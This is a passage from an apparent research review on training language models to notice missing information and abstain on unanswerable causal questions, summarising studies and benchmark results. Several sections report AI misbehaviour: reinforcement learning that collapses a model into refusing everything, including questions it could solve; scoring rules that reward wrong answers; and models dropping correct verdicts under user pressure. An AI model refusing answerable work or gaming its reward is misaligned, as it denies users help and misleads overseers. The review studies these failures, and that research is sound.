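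Asking for missing information is useful only if the model can use the reply. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models in conversations of up to four turns. Its method, GRIL, takes a mathematics problem and removes a sentence that contains a number. If the model says that information is missing, the program supplies the sentence and the model can solve the problem. If the model answers anyway, it gets no reward for that turn and receives a message that something is wrong.

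The reward gives a weight of 0.3 to noticing that information is missing and 0.7 to solving the problem once it is complete. The score for noticing halves with each turn the model wastes. If both scores start at 1, a model that asks for the missing information at once and then solves the problem gets 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, while one that first invents a number gets 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85. Half the training problems are already complete, and the model loses 2 points if it asks for information on those.

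GRIL raised the share of incomplete problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B spotted from 4.6% to 90.8%, and the share it eventually solved from 1.8% to 61.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached only 64.6% and 31.6%. The larger Qwen2.5-3B spotted slightly more incomplete problems with fine-tuning than with GRIL (90.3% against 88.0%), but solved more with GRIL (73.5% against 62.7%). All the models tested were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

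A causal version could simulate a user who knows how people came to take the treatment. If the user says "by lottery", the model should report 0.4. If the user says "they chose for themselves", it should give the range and propose a study. In GRIL, supplying the missing sentence always makes the problem solvable, but a user with a causal question may not know the answer or may confirm that the effect is unidentifiable. The simulated users should therefore give all these replies. *Abstain-R1* (2026) takes a related approach without the conversation, rewarding both the refusal and the quality of the clarification that follows.

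### Collapse into constant refusal or constant answering

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to refuse everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the scoring rule described earlier, which penalizes wrong answers and gives abstaining a score of 0.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 20% of the hard ones. Answering an easy question earns 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 points on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that answers everything averages −0.7 points per question, so training first makes it less willing to answer any question, including the easy ones.

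The model may then get stuck. If it answers with probability $p$, the reward's influence on that probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.008 at $p = 0.008$, because a model that almost never answers almost never discovers that an answer would have earned points. Training usually also penalises a model for drifting away from its original behaviour, which ought to pull it back. Let $v$ be the log-odds of answering and $v_0$ their original value. Che and colleagues show that the strength of the pull depends on

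$$p(1-p)\,(v - v_0),$$

so it fades along with the reward's influence.

They then produced the collapse in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On questions it could solve, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, so the training curve looks like progress. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

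GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers, because it divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If one reply in a group of eight gives an answer and the other seven abstain, a right answer gets an adjusted score of +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, whatever threshold the designer intended.

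The marks proposed earlier for causal questions could cause the same collapse. Suppose half the questions are unidentifiable. A model that always gives a number, and gets every identifiable effect right, averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, while one that always says "the data cannot determine the effect" averages 0.25. Until the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, it scores much higher by refusing every question than by answering every one.

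The opposite collapse also occurs. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find its way through mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and walking to a nearby safe square earned less. When the safe square earned 0.3 points or more, the network soon went there every time, but when it earned 0.1, the network almost never went there.

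Their remedy replaces the average reward with

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr),$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm of a probability falls ever more steeply as the probability approaches zero, so the pressure to recover does not fade when success becomes rare. Arora and colleagues trained one language model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% compared with the boldest, and successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In a causal version, a correct abstention would count as a success on an unidentifiable question. On an identifiable one, abstaining would rank between a right answer and a wrong one.

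Che and colleagues instead train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, which they score with the Brier score. After training, the operator sets a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so whether confidence stated in words would work as well is still untested.

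The Brier score alone would give a model an incentive to answer wrongly. If the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence scores 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a larger reward for being right. For causal questions, a model could report the probability that an effect is identifiable. The Brier score would be enough for that report, because the model cannot change whether the effect is identifiable.

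### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Language models often name a flaw in a causal claim and then accept the claim. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap on questions with missing facts and tried to close it with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model first writes a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable", and must stop and abstain if the verdict is "unanswerable". The reward depends on whether the final reply matches the verdict, and the model loses a point for refusing an answerable question.

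| Model and training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| With plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
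| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated cases in which a model noticed a gap but answered anyway. It helped less with noticing gaps, and the Qwen model still missed more than a quarter of them. It also made the two models refuse 7.6% and 5.3% of answerable questions.

A missing number in a word problem is often easy to spot, but recognising a front-door problem takes several steps of reasoning. A model that had to judge whether a causal question is answerable before taking those steps might refuse simply because there is a hidden variable. The judging stage should therefore include the work of identification, such as listing the paths and trying the front-door formula, and leave only the estimation for later.

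Models' internal activity also suggests that recognising an unanswerable question and declining to answer it are partly separate. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) computes a score from a model's internal activity just before it replies, and the sign of the score correctly predicts whether the model will answer in 97.6% of cases. The score is usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the activity contains information about answerability, but for 27% of unanswerable questions the sign still predicts an answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) also finds an internal signal for impossible coding tasks, and treats recognising such tasks as a separate ability from refusing harmful requests. If the two abilities are separate, ordinary safety training may not teach a model to abstain from answering impossible questions.

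### Yielding to pressure

A model may abstain correctly and then give in when the user objects, much as some models in Chang's tests abandoned correct answers. Training could add a second user message to each question. In some conversations, the user insists on a number or says "I think you're wrong", and the model should keep its verdict. In others, the user reveals that a lottery assigned the treatment, and the model should change its verdict. Both kinds are needed because practice with empty objections alone could make a model ignore real information.

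Some evidence suggests that models can be trained to resist instructions to act on flawed analyses. In a small test of this in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026), training raised the share of flawed analyses that a model declined to act on from 25% to 100%.

### Calling an identification tool

A model could call a program that runs the ID algorithm instead of learning to judge identifiability itself. The model would read the story, write down the graph and pass it to the program, which would return a formula or report failure. The CausalDS results suggest that this would prevent many errors, since the agents reconstructed the graphs almost perfectly but drew the wrong conclusions from them. Given the right graph, the algorithm's output is always correct for the assumptions that a graph can express, whereas the UniCo-trained models still got 16% to 26% of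 their identifiability questions wrong.

The program cannot check whether the graph is right. If the user never mentions a hidden cause and the model leaves it out of the graph, the program may return a formula for an effect that is unidentifiable. The model also has to recognise the question as causal, check for overlap and consider assumptions that the graph cannot express. If the program reports failure, the model has to tell the user rather than run a regression anyway.

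If the model can use the program, training could concentrate on teaching it to draw the graph, ask how people came to take the treatment, and report the result faithfully. The program can also help write the training examples. Chen and colleagues used DoWhy, a free causal-inference library, to find the adjustment sets and mediators for the worked solutions in CauGym.

### Learned identifiability scores

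A third option is a network that estimates identifiability directly from data. Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, built one for industrial measurements over time. They trained it on simulated systems, some with hidden confounding and others with front-door or instrument structures. For each pair of variables, it outputs an estimated effect, the probability that the true effect is zero and the probability that the effect is identifiable. They rank possible causal links by the product of the estimated effect's size, the probability that the true effect isn't zero and the probability that it is identifiable.

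Talupula and Sharma describe these outputs as "learned heuristics, not formal guarantees". The two-worlds table shows why no guarantee is possible. Suppose 90% of the training simulations that produce this table used random assignment, and the effect counts as identifiable only in those. The best-calibrated score is then 90%, whether the table came from world A or world B.

Such a score may still be a useful warning when nobody can supply a graph. Talupula and Sharma applied their network to 1,275 variables from a paper mill. These variables form about 1.6 million ordered pairs, far too many for an engineer to examine one by one. When a user asks a single question, a language model can ask how the treatment was assigned.

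## Does the skill carry over from synthetic problems to real studies?

No published study appears to have trained a model on synthetic problems and then checked whether it abstains correctly on real ones. Such a test would be hard to run because real studies have no oracle labels, and very few pose a question that their data cannot answer. The evidence so far is indirect and comes from models that plan or audit analyses of real data, and from one attempt to train a model to judge evidence without a formal answer key.

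### Real studies have no answer key

The ID algorithm can determine whether an effect is identifiable in a synthetic problem because the generator supplies the causal graph. The graph for a real study is a claim about the world that experts may reject.

For example, the benchmark from Sawarni and colleagues includes a study of whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in the next. A campaign sent mail to randomly chosen voters around the November 2007 municipal elections, and the benchmark uses the mail as an instrument for voting in November. The question is how voting in November affected turnout in the January 2008 primary among people whose November turnout depended on the mail.

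This effect is identifiable only if the mail influenced January turnout solely by getting people to vote in November. A sceptic could object that the mail may have made some people more interested in politics, including some who stayed at home in November. The graph would then need a direct arrow from the mail to January turnout, which would make the effect unidentifiable. The voting records could fit either graph. Two experts who understand identification theory perfectly could therefore label this question differently if they disagree about how voters respond to mail.

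### Why published studies contain so few unanswerable questions

In the real-world sources behind CausalDS, 99.6% of the effects are presented as identifiable, though nobody can check whether the assumptions behind them were true. Leban and colleagues explain that published problems are usually meant to be solvable. A researcher who finds that the data cannot answer a question will often change the question or drop the project. Benchmark builders then filter the published studies again. Sawarni and colleagues, for instance, chose papers with a "clear and defensible identification strategy".

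A model trained on such a collection would learn to answer every time. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of unidentifiable effects and wrongly flags 5% of identifiable ones. Out of 1,000 questions, 4 of them about unidentifiable effects, it would flag about 53, and fewer than 4 of those flags would be correct. Abstaining on every flagged question would be the right choice 95% of the time overall, compared with 99.6% for always answering. Training would therefore teach the model to ignore a useful signal. The model would also see many papers that name an instrument and then report an effect, which could strengthen the habit of treating any instrument as sufficient.

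With the same ability, the model's abstentions would be right more often if more of the questions were unidentifiable. If half were, 95% of its abstentions would be right, and if a tenth were, 67% would be. Nobody knows what share of the questions people put to language models are unidentifiable. It could be far higher than 0.4%, because people ask about whatever data they happen to have. Leban and colleagues set a target of 10% for their realistic exam.

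### A known graph does not always settle the label

One CausalDS problem, scene_000700, shows that even a synthetic label can be open to dispute. It asks for an average treatment effect (ATE) in a graph where adjusting for a confounder identifies the effect. But the confounder almost completely decides who takes the treatment. When people are sorted into tenths by their value of the confounder, the shares who take it are:

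| Tenth | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share treated | 100% | 95% | 68% | 42% | 9% | 0% |

In six of the ten groups, everyone made the same choice, so the overlap condition fails in the sample and the estimate depends on the curve the analyst assumes. The true effect is 0.42. Linear and quadratic adjustments give 0.34 to 0.41, and a more flexible curve gives 0.11. For most people, the data also contain only noisy measurements of the confounder, and regressions that first reconstruct it give 0.20 or 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. Six of the twelve models gave good answers in some runs and very bad ones in others.

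Leban and colleagues count the bad answers as estimation errors, and a model that declined to answer because of the missing overlap would score zero. That seems harsh, because the sample cannot show whether the missing comparisons are rare or never occur. If they never occur, the effect cannot be identified without an assumption about the shape of the curve. A fairer grader would also accept a conditional answer, such as "0.41 if the relationship is linear".

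The wording of a problem can matter too. In the changed-story test described earlier, Leban and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B four stories for each of ten problems. The results were mostly stable, but on a front-door problem, both models wrongly abstained on the same two stories and tried to estimate the effect on the other two. On an unidentifiable problem, Qwen abstained correctly on three stories but failed on the fourth, in which rain gauges and satellites gave two indirect measurements of the true rainfall. It used an argument from proximal causal inference, a method that uses such measurements to deal with a hidden confounder, but left out the extra assumptions the method needs. The test is small, since each model tried each story only once, but real studies vary in wording much more than these stories do.

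### How models handle real datasets

Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 on 120 questions from political science papers and 54 from textbooks. The gap reported earlier, between naming the right type of design (81%) and getting every detail right (38%), varied a lot between designs. (The table leaves out the single randomised trial, which the model got right.)

| Design | Questions | Right type | Every detail right | Median error in the estimate |
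|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrument | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |

Some of these errors reflect the labels as much as the model. GPT-5.3 made 33 mistakes about the type of design, and in 24 of them it mistook an observational study of home visits to young children for a randomised trial. The data came from a randomised trial, but researchers had removed a non-random part of the treated group to make the dataset observational. The model may have remembered the trial, though Sawarni and colleagues blame the word "assignment" in the question. Excluding those 24 questions, the model named the right type 94% of the time.

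The low score for regression discontinuity may also be partly due to terminology. This design compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost. In 28 answers, the model called the result a "local average treatment effect", whereas the official answer was "conditional average treatment effect". Sawarni and colleagues say that the model confused the effect at the cutoff with the effect on compliers. But economists often use "local" for the effect at a cutoff too, so the model may have meant the right effect. Accepting its term would raise its score for full designs from 38% to at most 54%.

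Other mistakes would matter in practice. In 42 cases the model left out variables it needed to adjust for. One study examines how having sisters affects men's views on gender roles, and uses the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 did not use the instrument and incorrectly answered that adjustment identified the ATE.

Even so, 83% of its estimates fell within the reference confidence interval, so an estimate close to the published one is weak evidence that a model chose a valid design. The benchmark also does not test whether a model would abstain, because every question has an answer. It accepts only one design per question, although Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that several may be defensible.

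*CauSciBench* (2026) compares real and synthetic problems more directly. It tested seven models on more than 300 questions from papers, textbooks, well-known datasets and simulations. The models consistently did worse on the real datasets, mainly because they chose the wrong method, and they often fell back on methods that measure only correlation. This suggests that success on synthetic problems overstates a model's ability on real ones. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because, according to Leban and colleagues, the benchmark scores answers to synthetic problems against the true effect, but answers to problems from papers against a reference estimate, which may itself be wrong.

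### An auditor that was harsher on real papers

A model can also check whether a study supports its assumptions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built a system called ARGUS to do this for difference-in-differences studies. It checks eleven points, including whether places with and without a policy would have followed parallel trends if nobody had introduced it. For each point, ARGUS searches the paper for relevant passages and rates the risk as low, medium or high. If it finds no relevant passage, it abstains.

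To test ARGUS, Zhang and colleagues wrote a short, sound study of an environmental policy and planted one flaw at a time. For some flaws, they removed evidence, such as a section of robustness checks. For others, they described a bad design in ordinary academic prose. ARGUS caught 8 of the 11 flaws and raised no false alarms on the sound version, while a keyword search caught 2. ARGUS missed three cases of removed evidence because it found no relevant passage and abstained.

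Synthetic benchmarks can easily mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' first attempt at this test, the detector caught every flaw because the planted sentences contained the phrases it searched for. The researchers then rewrote the flaws without those phrases.

ARGUS raised no false alarms on the synthetic study, but it did much worse on real papers. Across 26 economics papers, it abstained on about 40% of its assessments. On five papers that two people had also labelled, it completed 33 assessments and rated the risk higher than the human label did in 25 of them. A correction rule removed most of this difference, but the rule was derived from the same papers, and agreement with the human labels stayed low.

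It is unclear which judgments were right. A human reader may forgive a missing check because the design seems sensible, and two annotators are too few to show whether other experts would agree with them. The synthetic tests used GPT-4o, which is now old. No one has yet tried ARGUS on a collection of climate-policy papers, its intended use.

### Training a model to judge evidence without a formal answer

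Yin tried to train this kind of judgment directly. The training material was short claims, some sound and some with a flaw such as confounding, a survey with many non-respondents, or data only on survivors. The model learned first from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the grader. In the main test, Yin told the model to act on the analysis and did not ask it whether the claim was sound.

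| Model | Correctly declined to act on a flawed claim | Wrongly refused a sound claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | 25% | 8.9% |
| A similar model with general reasoning training | 10% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with answers paired with the wrong claims | 5% | 91.1% |

With only 40 flawed claims per model, the true rate after training could be as low as 91%, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The comparison with mismatched answers shows that the model needed correct examples, not just practice at refusing. General reasoning training did not help.

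The untrained model rejected 75% to 85% of the flawed claims when Yin explicitly asked it to evaluate them, so training seems to have taught it mostly to act on flaws it could already recognise. That would be valuable, since models often name a flaw and then ignore it. But the worked examples alone also produced a score of 100%, so the study does not show that reinforcement learning added anything.

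The ratings are the weakest part of the study. Two language-model sessions judged the responses to flawed claims without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed on all 160. Yin did not record which models these were, so they may have been the same model making the same mistakes. No human expert checked the results, and Yin has not released the raw responses. A different automatic judge produced the figures for sound claims. It had rated 56% of the mismatched model's responses to flawed claims correct, while the two sessions rated only 5% correct. Yin had the two sessions recheck 18 of the trained model's responses to sound claims, and they found at most one wrong refusal. However, only 5 of the 281 sound claims differed in kind from the training material.

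The flaws were also deliberately obvious, so a model that learns to spot a survey with many non-respondents may not have learned to decide whether mail in November could affect turnout in January.

### Grading real cases fairly

A grader could avoid the dispute about the mail by stating the assumptions in the question. In one version, the mail affects January turnout only through November turnout, and it discourages nobody from voting. In another, it may also affect January turnout directly. The effect of voting in November on voting in January, among people whom the mail persuaded to vote in November, is identifiable in the first version but not in the second. Asking for the average effect among all voters would create another unanswerable question from the same study, so this method would also help with the shortage of such questions.

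A test that states the assumptions and grades the model's answers against them could show whether the model reasons correctly about real variables and untidy descriptions, but not whether it would have thought of the crucial assumption by itself. To check that, another test could leave the assumptions out and ask the model to list the ones its answer depends on.

Panels of experts could show which assumptions are plausible. Each expert should give a verdict and a reason before hearing the others. If nine out of ten reject an assumption, their verdict is a reasonable label. If they split five to five, it makes little sense to mark either answer wrong, and the best response identifies the disputed assumption. The annotators in the ARGUS pilot agreed on a single label for each point, which hides any disagreement among them. Even a unanimous panel shows only what experts believe, and a whole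 field can share a mistake.

Researchers could use randomised trials to check a model's abstentions without relying on opinion. For example, observational studies once suggested that hormone therapy protected women's hearts, but a large trial reported in 2002 that it did not. Researchers could collect many pairs of observational studies and later trials, show a model only the observational data, and see whether it abstains more often when the trial disagreed. Suppose it answers 120 questions and abstains on 80. If the observational estimate matches the trial in 75% of the cases it answers and 40% of those it declines, its abstentions help identify unreliable estimates, which would not be true if the match rate were 60% in both groups.

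Trials cannot show whether the data in an individual study can answer the causal question, though, because an observational estimate may match a trial by luck, as it would in world A, or differ because the trial recruited different people. But if a trial studied the same population and its result falls clearly outside the range a model gave, either the range or one of its assumptions is wrong.

Models may also have memorized the results of famous trials. The safest test would use trials that are still running and record the model's answers before anyone knows the results.
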